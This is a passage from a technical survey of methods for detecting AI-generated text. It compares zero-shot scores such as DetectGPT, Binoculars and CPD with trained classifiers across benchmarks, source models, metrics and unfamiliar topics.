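DetectGPT's worst results come from *DetectRL*, a benchmark that Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) designed to resemble real use. It contains abstracts, news, stories and reviews, with model text from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama 2. Much of the model text has been altered, for example by paraphrasing, adding spelling mistakes or mixing in human sentences. Some of it comes from prompts designed to make the output sound more human. On this benchmark, DetectGPT's AUROC averaged 0.344 across the four kinds of text.

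An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector ranks most pairs in the wrong order. Here the human text gets the higher score in nearly two out of three pairs, and thresholds over much of the detector's range would flag a larger share of human texts than of model texts.

Flagging low scores instead of high ones would not be a reliable fix, although it would turn the AUROC of 0.344 into 0.656. DetectGPT's AUROC on DetectRL was 0.122 for news and 0.590 for stories, so reversing the rule would improve detection on news but worsen it on stories. It would also lower the AUROC on unaltered text from GPT-3.5 from 0.783 to 0.217. A user would have to know the genre, the source model and how someone had altered the text before deciding whether to flag high or low scores.

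The alterations probably account for much of the reversal. If a model's text contains a misspelled word and T5 replaces it, the replacement is likely to be correctly spelled and more probable. The rewrite then has a higher log-probability than the original, which DetectGPT treats as a sign of human writing. Wu and colleagues found that small changes of this kind hurt zero-shot detectors more than paraphrasing did. But DetectGPT also fell below 0.5 on unaltered text from GPT-4 Turbo, so the reversal can occur without alterations.

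Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.580 across the four kinds of text in DetectRL, and Binoculars averaged 0.870. Binoculars was much weaker on Claude Instant (AUROC 0.552) than on any of the other three source models.

### Borrowing a commercial model's probabilities

One remedy is to score the text with a commercial model. Some interfaces used to return the log-probability of each token in a submitted text, along with the probabilities of the few most likely alternatives. That is enough for a plain log-probability score, but Fast-DetectGPT needs the whole distribution to calculate μ and σ. Glimpse, a method developed by Bao and colleagues, estimates the rest of the distribution.

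Suppose the interface returns 0.37, 0.24 and 0.11 for the three likeliest tokens, which leaves 0.28 for all the others. The simplest version of Glimpse assumes that each later probability is a fixed fraction λ of the one before it:

p(*k*) = 0.11 × λ^(*k* − 3) for every rank *k* above 3

The probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes λ at about 0.72. The fourth token then gets 0.079, the fifth 0.057, and so on. Glimpse doesn't have to identify these tokens, because μ and σ depend only on the probabilities.

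This crude estimate works well. Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC across the five commercial models was 0.95 with GPT-3.5 as the scoring model, compared with 0.91 when it used GPT-J and GPT-Neo. The gain was largest on Gemini 1.5 Pro, where the AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.92. GPT-3.5 has no access to Gemini's word probabilities, so the improvement can't come only from scoring text with the model that wrote it. Bao and colleagues nevertheless suggest that advanced models may be the best defence against the text they generate, much as Zellers and colleagues had argued for GROVER.

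Glimpse depends on which probabilities companies return. Wong and colleagues note that OpenAI's current interface no longer provides the GPT-4 probabilities that Glimpse used by default, so they could not run that version on the three newest models in their comparison. They used an older OpenAI model, davinci-002, instead, and Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.930 over all eight models. Access to probabilities remains unreliable even for text that a model has just generated. Users report errors or empty lists when they request the top alternatives from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

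### Fitting the scoring model to the source

The alternative is to make an open model behave more like the source. In *DALD*, Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2024) show why a fixed scoring model needs updating. When they ran Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo on text from successive versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, its accuracy moved erratically and mostly fell, with an especially sharp drop for one GPT-3.5 update.

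DALD collects about 5,000 prompts and replies from a commercial model and fine-tunes an open model to predict the replies token by token. Like Pangram's later detector, it uses LoRA, but it doesn't train the model to output "human" or "model". The fine-tuned model still predicts text, with probabilities closer to those of the source model, and any zero-shot formula can use them.

Fitting the scoring model, Llama-2-7B, to GPT-4's text raised Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.98 on GPT-4's medical answers and from 0.71 to almost 1 on its news text. DetectGPT's AUROC on the same medical answers rose less, from 0.53 to 0.70. The fitted model also helped detect text from other sources. On ChatGPT's medical answers, it raised the AUROC from 0.905 to 0.983, and training on ChatGPT's own text raised it to 0.985. Zeng and colleagues infer that the commercial models of the time had similar word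 preferences.

The gains were smaller when Wong and colleagues tested the released DALD model on their eight sources. Fast-DetectGPT's mean rose from 0.893 to 0.923, but its score on GPT-4 Turbo fell. Binoculars fell from 0.974 to 0.866 when it used the DALD model in place of its usual Falcon pair. A plausible reason is that Binoculars depends on the relationship between two models, and changing one of them to resemble GPT-4 can disrupt that relationship.

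Wong and colleagues' own method, kNNProxy, leaves the model's weights alone. It first goes through a collection of model-written text and stores millions of short contexts, each with the token that came next. When a suspicious passage arrives, it looks up the stored contexts most similar to the one at each position. The tokens that followed those contexts form a second probability distribution, in which closer matches count for more. The program then mixes the two:

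p(token) = λ × p(scoring model) + (1 − λ) × p(retrieved examples)

Here λ is the weight given to the scoring model's probabilities. For example, if the scoring model gives "salt", "pepper" and "thyme" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the retrieved examples give 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, then with λ at 0.5 the combined probabilities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Making such corrections throughout a passage moves the scores towards those the source model would have given.

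With a store of GPT-4 replies, kNNProxy raised the mean AUROC on the eight commercial models from 0.893 to 0.954 for Fast-DetectGPT and from 0.974 to 0.990 for Binoculars. The retrieved examples don't account for all of the gain. The Fast-DetectGPT version also switched to the Falcon models, and kNNProxy limits how low a single token's log-probability can go, so that a few very unlikely words don't dominate the average. In a separate test, this limit alone raised the AUROC from 0.911 to 0.943.

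On DetectRL, Fast-DetectGPT improved from 0.580 to 0.992 and Binoculars from 0.870 to 0.999, but the store came from the benchmark's own training portion, so it contained text on the same subjects from the same source models. Wong and colleagues also report a harder test, in which the store was built from one kind of text and used on the others. Binoculars' F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the TPR and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.77 to 0.91 in that test.

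### Is this still zero-shot?

DALD and kNNProxy are still zero-shot detectors in the sense used so far, because neither trains a classifier. They also use no human text to adjust the scoring model. But they need hundreds or thousands of samples from commercial models, and someone has to collect new ones if later models write differently. Mitchell and colleagues objected to trained detectors partly because such detectors need retraining for each new model, and much of that objection also applies to DALD and kNNProxy.

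When Wong and colleagues tried stores of samples from different models, GPT-4's text gave better results on Claude 3 Sonnet than text from an older Claude model did (0.966 against 0.916). The stores could differ in quality as well as in source, but the result suggests that the scoring model is partly learning how chatbots write in general, which is also what a trained detector learns.

Other methods also use example texts. *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (2026) corrects ordinary token scores from GPT-2 using only four adjustable numbers, which are set by training on text from models such as Llama 2. Chen and Khisti (2025), in *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, sort each token's log-probability into one of a few levels and count how often a passage moves from one level to another. Their detector then checks whether those counts are closer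 to those from a fixed collection of human text or from one of model text. It doesn't adjust a neural network, but it needs labelled examples of both kinds of text.

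## Which approach catches more text from recent models?

A trained detector catches far more text than a zero-shot test does, as long as its developer had samples from the model that wrote the text. The best evidence comes from studies that run both kinds of detector on the same passages. In the most direct of these, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, David compared RoBERTa classifiers with Binoculars on text from eight commercial models.

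### RoBERTa against Binoculars

The human writing came from scientific articles on arXiv, BBC news reports, and stories that Reddit users wrote in response to prompts. Each language model wrote its own version at a temperature of 1, given the article's title, a summary of the news report, or the original story prompt. David removed irregular spacing, quotation marks around the text, and labels such as "Abstract:" because a classifier could have used them as shortcuts. He also cut every passage to at most 256 tokens, or about 180 words.

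For each source model, David fine-tuned a separate RoBERTa-base on labelled text from that model. Binoculars used its standard pair of Falcon models. The table gives the TPR of both detectors at 1% FPR. David had no news articles from Anthropic's models.

| Source model | Academic, RoBERTa | Academic, Binoculars | News, RoBERTa | News, Binoculars | Stories, RoBERTa | Stories, Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
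| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99% | 62% | 100% | 41% | 97% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1% | 97% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0% | 99% | 9% | 98% | 27% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 0% | 100% | 11% | 97% | 30% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 100% | 49% | – | – | 99% | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 11% | – | – | 99% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | 5% | – | – | 97% | 62% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 99% | 6% | – | – | 95% | 81% |

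RoBERTa caught at least 95% of the text in every case. Binoculars caught more than RoBERTa only on GPT-3.5's stories, and it caught none of the academic text from the three later OpenAI models. The newest model in the table, Claude 4 Sonnet, dates from May 2025, so the table doesn't cover the models people use now.

David thinks this is because newer models write prose that is statistically closer to human prose, especially in formal genres. He also suggests that GPT-3.5 may resemble the Falcon models more than later systems do, which would make it easier for Binoculars to detect. But a model's age can't fully explain the results. OpenAI released GPT-4o a month before Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet Binoculars caught 40% of one model's stories and 80% of the other's. It also did better on stories from Claude 4 Sonnet than on stories from the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

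### How a detector can rank well and catch nothing

Binoculars looks much better on the same academic passages when judged by AUROC or accuracy. The last column of this table shows the TPR each AUROC would imply if the human and model scores formed two bell curves of equal width.

| Source model | AUROC | Accuracy | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR implied by bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.99 | 99% | 62% | 83% |
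| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 81% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.93 | 86% | 0% | 41% |
| o4-mini | 0.80 | 73% | 0% | 13% |

A detector can have an AUROC of 0.93 and a TPR of zero at 1% FPR because the 1% threshold depends only on the few human texts that look most like model text. Suppose a detector scores 100 human abstracts and 100 model abstracts. Five of the human abstracts are so formulaic that they score above every model abstract, and the other 95 score below every model abstract. The model abstract has the higher score in 95% of human-model pairs, so the AUROC is 0.95. But a threshold that flags only one human abstract must be higher than the scores of the other four formulaic ones, and therefore higher than the score of every model abstract. The TPR is therefore 0% at 1% FPR, though it would be 100% at 5% FPR.

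In general, if the TPR is *t* when the FPR reaches α, the curve of TPR against FPR can't be higher than *t* before that point or higher than 1 after it. The area under it therefore has a ceiling:

AUROC ≤ 1 − α × (1 − *t*)

A detector that catches no AI-generated text at a 1% false positive rate (FPR) can still have an AUROC as high as 0.99. An AUROC below 0.99 therefore guarantees nothing about the true positive rate (TPR) at 1% FPR, and an AUROC of 0.995 guarantees only a TPR of at least 50%.

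The bell-curve column suggests that the real scores don't follow a bell curve. Either Binoculars gives a few human papers unusually machine-like scores, or the model's papers score so close together that none of them stands out. The thesis doesn't give the score distributions needed to tell which.

The exact zeros also come from small samples. David had 800 labelled texts per genre for o4-mini, half of them human, and 667 for GPT-4.1. Even if every human text had gone into the test set, 1% of them would have been only three or four documents. The GPT-4o set was larger, with about 2,000 human texts per genre before David split it for training and testing. Binoculars still caught none of the academic passages in that set.

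The same problem can mislead people who compare two detectors. *Beyond Easy Wins* reports that, on Reddit posts, a trained detector called RADAR had a much higher AUROC than a simple token-rank test, but the two tied on a combined score the paper proposes for practical use.

### What happens without samples from the right model

Each RoBERTa classifier in the first comparison was trained on text from the same model it was tested on. David also tested the classifiers on text from the same company's other models. In the next two tables, columns give the model that generated the training text, and rows give the model that generated the test text. The figures are TPRs at 1% FPR, averaged over ten training runs.

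| Tested on | Trained on o4-mini | Trained on GPT-4.1 | Trained on GPT-4o | Trained on GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98% | 75% | 53% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96% | 96% | 81% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 80% | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 65% | 89% | 97% |

| Tested on | Trained on Claude 4 Sonnet | Trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Trained on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Trained on Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
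| Claude 4 Sonnet | 96% | 88% | 85% | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 89% | 79% | 55% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87% | 81% | 91% | 69% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48% | 43% | 58% | 85% |

A classifier trained on GPT-3.5 caught 92% of GPT-4o's text but only 22% of o4-mini's. Much of the trained detector's lead over Binoculars therefore depends on having samples from the model being detected, though samples from a similar model can be enough. The classifier trained on o4-mini did as well on GPT-4.1 as the one trained on GPT-4.1 itself, and the classifier trained on Claude 4 Sonnet beat the Claude 3.7 Sonnet classifier on 3.7's text.

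David concludes that classifiers trained on newer models generally work better on older models' text than the reverse. Most of the OpenAI pairs fit this pattern, but Claude 3 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet do not. The Opus classifier caught 58% of Sonnet's text, while the Sonnet classifier caught only 48% of Opus's. The Claude classifiers also did worse on their own models' text here (85% to 96%) than in the first comparison (95% to 100%), and David doesn't explain the difference.

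A classifier trained on a different model can still catch more of a recent model's text than Binoculars does. Averaged over the three genres, Binoculars caught about 14% of o4-mini's text, while the GPT-3.5 classifier caught 22%. On the oldest models the order can reverse. Binoculars averaged 67% on GPT-3.5, where the o4-mini classifier caught 56%, and about 72% on Claude 3 Opus, where the classifiers trained on other Claude models caught between 43% and 58%. These comparisons are rough because David doesn't break the transfer results down by genre.

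### Training on every model at once

A developer who doesn't know which model to expect can train a detector on text from many models. David trained such detectors on all four OpenAI models, on all four Anthropic models, and on all eight together, this time aiming for an FPR of 0.1%. Each detector used DeBERTa-v3-large, a stronger encoder from Microsoft, and was trained in two stages. After ordinary fine-tuning, the second stage repeated the human texts that scored highest and the model texts that scored close to the threshold, and added penalties to the loss when human scores rose too high. David then set the threshold using large pools of human writing.

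David ran each version three times with different random seeds. A seed is the number that sets a program's random choices, such as how it divides the examples between training and development and their order in training. Ideally, changing the seed makes little difference to the results. The table gives the average TPR at 0.1% FPR, with the worst and best runs in brackets.

| Source model | Trained on one company's models | Trained on both companies' models |
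|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% (11–68%) | 36% (5–88%) |
| GPT-4o | 73% (58–95%) | 38% (8–90%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 43% (27–69%) | 33% (3–78%) |
| o4-mini | 51% (36–67%) | 30% (4–67%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48% (42–58%) | 36% (7–80%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59% (37–91%) | 35% (8–82%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% (22–74%) | 36% (18–70%) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 53% (25–77%) | 37% (15–79%) |

For every source model, one run caught between 67% and 90% of the text and the other two caught at most 21%, so the averages in the last column don't represent any single run. David infers that mixing the two companies' text makes detection at a low FPR harder, but three runs that vary this much are too few to establish it.

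With a slightly looser threshold, the detector trained on all eight models caught much more text, reaching 90% of each model's text at an average FPR of 0.5% to 0.6%. David found those thresholds by searching for the point where the TPR reached 90%. That search requires labelled model text, so a user with only human writing couldn't have found them in advance. He attributes the instability to the small training sets, the short passages and the many second-stage settings that he didn't fully tune.

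### Do other benchmarks agree?

*DETECTRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve detectors on a much larger collection, which extends the earlier DetectRL benchmark to eight languages. The collection has 3.46 million texts of six kinds, including news, novels and marketing copy. The human texts predate 2022, and the model texts come from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen-Max. Two thirds of the collection is for training and one third for testing.

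The benchmark reports F1 averaged over the human and model classes, on a scale of 0 to 100. A detector that flags nothing still scores 33, because it labels every human text correctly. The last column converts the scores into an approximate TPR, assuming equal numbers of human and model texts and an FPR of exactly 1%.

| Detector | Best F1 | F1 at 1% FPR | Approximate TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
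| XLM-RoBERTa (trained) | 99.95 | 99.50 | nearly 100% |
| mDeBERTa (trained) | 99.96 | 99.50 | nearly 100% |
| Binoculars | 75.87 | 59.75 | 30% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 54.22 | 42.43 | 9% |
| Log-probability | 66.89 | 38.09 | 5% |

*Mixture of Detectors* (2025) reports a gap between the two approaches about as wide as the one in David's thesis. A fine-tuned classifier was 99.5% accurate, compared with 96.4% for Fast-DetectGPT and 72.2% for Binoculars. Shen and colleagues caution that such comparisons are uneven because only the classifier has trained on the benchmark's own data.

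*DETECTRL-X*, though, reports much more encouraging results than David on transfer to new models. When the test text came from a generator absent from the training data, XLM-RoBERTa's F1 at 1% FPR fell only from 99.5 to 99.1. A likely reason is that all four generators date from 2024 and 2025, while David's worst case involved models released two years apart. Wu and colleagues also had far more training text. Their result suggests that a classifier can detect text from an unfamiliar model of the same period, but it provides little evidence about models released two years later.

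*Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) compared fine-tuned encoders with plain perplexity on two collections of human and model answers to questions. ChatGPT wrote the model answers in one collection, and Mistral-7B wrote those in the other. The researchers matched each human answer with a model answer within 20% of its length. RoBERTa's AUROC was above 0.999 on both collections, while perplexity, measured with five small models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families, ranged from 0.89 to 0.93. RoBERTa still scored higher than perplexity, at 0.97, when it was trained on one collection and tested on the other.

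In the same paper, model text had lower perplexity than human text. Under the smallest GPT-2, the median was 11.4 for ChatGPT's answers and 44.3 for the human ones. The paper calls this a "critical polarity inversion", but GLTR was built on the same assumption in 2019, and Mitchell and colleagues used it for their log-probability baseline. The result is inverted only if one assumes that high perplexity indicates machine text. One would also expect low perplexity from the sampling settings, at least for Mistral-7B, which generated text at a temperature of 0.7 with *p* = 0.9.

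Tang and colleagues scored text from two open OpenAI models with Falcon-7B's log-probabilities. The AUROC was 0.78 for GPT-OSS-120B, so its text was usually more predictable than human text. The pattern reversed for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, with an AUROC of 0.03, meaning the human text was more predictable in nearly every pair of human and AI texts.

### Why Binoculars' results vary so much

Wong and colleagues found a mean AUROC of 0.974 for Binoculars on text from eight commercial models, which seems hard to reconcile with the zeros David reported. The choice of metric could explain much of the conflict. On GPT-4o's news articles, David also found an AUROC of 0.97 for Binoculars, but a TPR of only 1% at a 1% FPR.

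The texts also differed. For five of the eight models, the test that Wong and colleagues used gave the model the first 30 tokens of a human text to continue, while David supplied only a title, summary or story prompt. A continuation has to fit the human opening, and if that opening stays in the passage, the detector has most of what the model was given. A separate prompt isn't in the passage, so the capybara problem returns. Genre matters too, since Binoculars did worst on academic writing in the thesis, and those five models wrote no scientific abstracts for the test.

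In *DETECTRL-X*, zero-shot detectors had F1 scores of roughly 45 to 65 on the shortest texts and 65 to 73 on the longest, so David's limit of 256 tokens probably made Binoculars less accurate. But Binoculars can still do poorly on longer text. Tang and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 tokens and ran Binoculars with the same Falcon models on three English benchmarks. The table also includes their own zero-shot detector, Context Perturbation Discrepancy (CPD). The TPRs are at 5% FPR, a looser standard than David's.

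| Benchmark | Binoculars, AUROC | Binoculars, TPR | CPD, AUROC | CPD, TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HART | 0.91 | 86% | 0.98 | 93% |
| DetectRL-X, English only | 0.68 | 9% | 0.92 | 66% |
| GEN | 0.46 | 24% | 0.94 | 80% |

Binoculars went from good to worse than chance, although the detector itself didn't change. It also scored low on the English part of DetectRL-X, so Falcon's handling of Arabic or Chinese can't fully explain its failure on that benchmark. Which benchmark is harder depends on the metric, because Binoculars ranked pairs much better on DetectRL-X than on GEN but caught less of the model text.

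### A better zero-shot score

CPD's results suggest that the weakness lies partly in the particular scores that Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT compute. It runs Falcon-7B twice at each position, once with all the preceding text and once with only the preceding token. The difference between the two log-probabilities is how much the earlier context helped to predict the word. CPD then subtracts the gain that the model would expect at that position, which is the KL divergence between the two predictions:

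score = (total gain − total expected gain) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the total gain if the model had chosen each token itself.

In the earlier example, "The soup needs more", the model gives "salt", "pepper" and "thyme" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If it saw only the word "more", it might give them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The context then raises the log-probability of "salt" by 0.69, leaves "pepper" unchanged and lowers "thyme" by 1.39. The expected gain is 0.6 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.1 × 1.39, or 0.28. Choosing "salt" adds 0.41 to the numerator, while choosing "thyme" subtracts 1.67. A high total means that the writer chose words that the earlier context favoured more often than the scoring model's probabilities would predict.

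Subtracting the expected gain raised the AUROC by 33 to 36 percentage points across the three benchmarks. Tang and colleagues chose the one-token context because it worked best on GEN's development data, so the GEN result may slightly overstate the method's accuracy, but CPD also led on the two benchmarks not used for that choice. CPD caught 37% of the text from GPT-OSS-20B, while another zero-shot score caught 60%. It also missed a third of the English model text in DetectRL-X at a 5% false positive rate, so it still trails classifiers trained on that benchmark.

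### Asking a language model directly

A third option is to show the passage to a chatbot and ask who wrote it. Researchers often call this "zero-shot" too, but it uses the chatbot's written answer rather than the probabilities of the words in the passage. In March 2026, Baidya and colleagues concluded that prompting performed far worse than fine-tuning. Their best AUROC from prompting was 0.91, with GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024.

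Much stronger models have since beaten that result. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on about 36,000 documents from 24 public datasets. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully model-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English texts. Pangram's trained detector, version 4.1, also caught 97% and flagged none of the human texts. On a smaller sample, accuracy at identifying who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

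Many of these datasets were public before the newest models finished training, so some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. Desai and colleagues checked this with 200 stories that people published or models generated after the detectors' training cut-offs. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but the company had little to gain from a finding that general-purpose chatbots match its product.

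## What happens when a trained detector meets new topics or new models?

A trained detector usually loses accuracy on text unlike its training examples. David's classifiers, for instance, missed much of the text from models released long before or after the ones they trained on. A new topic can instead make a detector label human writing as machine-written with near certainty.

### Early evidence

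Soon after GPT-2 appeared, Bakhtin, Gross and colleagues at Facebook and Harvard measured the effect of a new topic in *Real or Fake?* (2019). They took 160-token passages of human text, had a language model replace the first or last 20 to 40 tokens, and trained a classifier to distinguish the altered passages from the originals. They did this separately for fiction, news and Wikipedia, each time with a generator trained on the same collection. The table gives accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

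| Classifier trained on | Fiction | News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 91.7% | 63.5% | 59.1% |
| News | 60.6% | 88.4% | 65.5% |
| Wikipedia | 70.9% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| The two collections not tested | 73.5% | 73.6% | 68.3% |
| All three | 90.4% | 88.5% | 80.9% |

The classifier trained on fiction did barely better than guessing on Wikipedia text. Training on two collections generally improved accuracy on the third, but accuracy reached its usual level only when the training data included the collection being tested.

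Changing the generator's architecture mattered less. On Wikipedia, a classifier trained on a transformer's text was 87.9% accurate on that text and 86.5% accurate on text from a convolutional network, an older design. When the classifier was trained on the convolutional network's text instead, accuracy fell from 92.9% on that text to 81.2% on the transformer's.

Accuracy depended heavily on the sampling method, as Ippolito and colleagues also found. All the training passages came from top-k sampling. When Bakhtin and colleagues trained a classifier on all three collections and tested it on GPT-2's text, it was 79% to 93% accurate on top-k samples but only 55% to 66% on unadjusted ones.

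Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that their classifiers had learned the patterns of generated text and classified anything without those patterns as human. The classifiers even scored strings of random words as more human than real prose.

OpenAI's GPT-2 detector made the same kind of error a year later. In *Authorship Attribution for Neural Text Generation*, Uchendu, Le and colleagues gave about a thousand news headlines, mostly about politics, to eight generators and compared the resulting articles with the human-written ones. The detector's F1 score averaged 0.65, slightly worse than the 0.67 it would have scored by labeling every article human. In a test that combined all eight generators, its precision and recall imply that it labeled about 97% of the machine articles as human.

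After further training on 20% of the new data, the same network averaged 0.97. GROVER's detector, which did not get this training, did best on GROVER's own articles. The articles were all news and mostly about politics, so these results are evidence of how detectors handle new source models but provide little evidence of how they handle new topics.

### How good a plain classifier is on familiar text

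Before testing new topics, Shen and colleagues asked how well an ordinary RoBERTa classifier does when it has trained on the right data. They used four benchmarks:

- IntelLabs, a collection of peer reviews from two machine-learning conferences, with machine reviews from five models.
- *MAGE* (2023), which combines ten collections of human text with the output of 27 models from GPT-3.5's time or earlier.
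- FAID, which contains student theses and paper abstracts, some of them written jointly by a person and a model.
- MIRAGE, which covers five kinds of text and 17 models, and includes human text that a model has polished or rewritten.

On the peer reviews, the specialised detector, Anchor, caught 63.5% of those written by GPT-4o and 59.7% of those written by Gemini 1.5 at a 0.1% false-positive rate. RoBERTa caught nearly all of both. RoBERTa makes much fuller use of the training reviews because it adjusts its whole network to them, while Anchor uses them only to set a threshold.

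The results on the other benchmarks were closer. FAID's own detector was more accurate than RoBERTa on familiar text (95.6% against 93.7%), but RoBERTa did better on essays from an English-language exam that neither had trained on (72.7% against 62.8%). On MAGE, RoBERTa had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.990 for Longformer, a similar network that can read eight times as much text at once.

The MIRAGE benchmark best illustrates what Shen and colleagues object to in earlier work. The paper that introduced it compared its own detector, DetectAnyLLM, with OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 detector without retraining the older one. The GPT-2 detector's AUROC was about 0.51 and DetectAnyLLM's was 0.934. When Shen and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the same 500 pairs of texts used to train DetectAnyLLM, the smaller version also reached 0.934 and the larger one reached 0.963. Most of DetectAnyLLM's apparent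 lead therefore came from having relevant training data.

This criticism doesn't apply to every earlier paper. *MAGE* trained BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 classifiers on its own data, and reported results for Longformer because it did best.

### Moving a detector to another benchmark

Shen and colleagues then tested each RoBERTa classifier on the other three benchmarks. The table gives the TPR at 1% FPR, with the AUROC in brackets.

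| Trained on | Peer reviews | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 99.9% (1.000) | 3.4% (0.533) | 34.0% (0.785) | 26.2% (0.752) |
| MAGE | 52.9% (0.931) | 80.1% (0.982) | 3.8% (0.718) | 24.2% (0.787) |
| FAID | 83.2% (0.949) | 3.5% (0.551) | 92.4% (0.997) | 37.5% (0.828) |
| MIRAGE | 89.1% (0.995) | 11.9% (0.605) | 4.2% (0.920) | 78.4% (0.976) |
| GPT-2 text (OpenAI's 2019 detector) | 11.3% (0.605) | 19.7% (0.725) | 1.1% (0.459) | 2.9% (0.511) |

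The peer-review classifier went from catching nearly all model text to catching only 3.4% of it in MAGE. The MIRAGE classifier had a high AUROC of 0.920 on FAID but caught only 4.2% of the model text. In David's thesis, Binoculars also had a high AUROC but a very low true positive rate.

Some transfers worked well. The MIRAGE classifier, trained on only 1,000 texts, caught 89% of the machine-written peer reviews, a higher share than it caught on its own benchmark. Machine-written peer reviews seem easy to detect, perhaps because they are all one kind of document and all come from fairly recent chatbots. MAGE was hard for every detector that hadn't been trained on it, and OpenAI's old detector did best among them. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between GPT-2 and the older models in MAGE.

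These tests change the topic, the source models and the prompts at once. The benchmarks also differ in what they count as machine text, since FAID and MIRAGE include text that people and models both contributed to. The low figures therefore can't be attributed to the topic alone. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) instead varies one factor at a time, across six ways of prompting, seven models and four datasets.

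In a second experiment, Shen and colleagues isolated the effect of topic by training RoBERTa on nine of MAGE's ten collections and testing it on the tenth, rotating through all ten. The same 27 models generated the AI text throughout. The average TPR at 1% FPR was 58.8%, compared with 80.1% when the training data covered every collection. It ranged from 87% on Reddit opinion posts to 27% on news articles. Each test used at most 500 human texts, so the figures for individual collections are rough.

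### Near-certain errors on human writing

In the second experiment, RoBERTa gave 3,019 of the 5,000 human texts from unfamiliar collections (60.4%) a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-written. Across human and model texts together, 99.4% of its scores were either above 0.95 or below 0.05, but only 69% of these confident classifications were correct. These figures imply that nearly all the confident mistakes were human texts labelled as machine text.

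The average AUROC was still 0.934, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a human text scores 0.97 and a model text scores 0.9999, both look almost certainly machine-written, but the pair still counts as correctly ordered. A threshold of 0.99 would separate the two, but a user would need human texts from the new collection to find that threshold.

The TPR at 1% FPR doesn't show this problem either, because the evaluation sets a new threshold using human texts from the unfamiliar collection. At the common threshold of 0.5, the detector would catch far more than 58.8% of the model text but also flag at least 60% of the human texts.

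*MAGE* reported a very similar result in 2023. On unfamiliar collections, its Longformer classifier had an AUROC of 0.93 and recognised 98.75% of the model texts, but it mislabelled 61.95% of the human ones. The new finding is that the detector gives these wrong answers near-certain scores, so a user can't avoid them by ignoring borderline scores.

Training may partly explain the certainty. Minimizing cross-entropy keeps pushing the network's scores towards 0 and 1 on its training examples, and doesn't train it to give unfamiliar text a middling score. This doesn't explain why the network mistakes human text for machine text. The classifiers that Bakhtin and colleagues trained tended to do the opposite, treating unfamiliar text as human. They were trained on text from only a few generators, while MAGE has 27, which may have led the later classifiers to treat a much wider range of text as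 machine-written.

### Why more training data didn't solve the problem

An obvious remedy is to train on more kinds of text. Shen and colleagues tested this by holding out one of four benchmarks at a time and combining the other three in several ways. They then compared the best result with the best from a classifier trained on a single benchmark. The figures are AUROCs.

| Benchmark held out | Best RoBERTa trained on one other benchmark | Best trained on all three others | Trained on the benchmark itself |
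|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 0.995 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| MAGE | 0.605 | 0.610 | 0.982 |
| FAID | 0.920 | 0.828 | 0.997 |
| MIRAGE | 0.828 | 0.868 | 0.976 |

Training on combined benchmarks improved detection on MIRAGE, made almost no difference on MAGE and hurt performance on FAID, where training on MIRAGE alone worked better. Extra texts help only if they resemble those the detector will be used on, and the FAID result suggests that less relevant examples can dilute useful ones. Shen and colleagues add that no training set can cover every kind of writing. They report only AUROC for this experiment, so it's unclear how much AI-generated text the classifiers trained on the combined data would catch at a low false-positive rate.

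### Adapting with a few examples

Shen and colleagues instead adjust the detector using a few labelled texts from the new setting. Ordinary fine-tuning on ten or twenty examples may change a large network too little to help, or make it fit those examples too closely. They therefore use meta-learning, which trains the network to be a good starting point for such small adjustments.

Each collection in the training data serves as a practice task:

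1. Take ten human texts and ten model texts from one collection, and adjust the detector's weights in three small steps to reduce its loss on them.
2. Measure the adjusted detector's loss on other texts from the same collection.
3. Go back to the starting weights and move them in the direction that would have reduced the loss in step 2.
4. Repeat with other collections, for 2,000 rounds in all.

If θ is the starting point and θ′ the weights after step 1, the update in step 3 is

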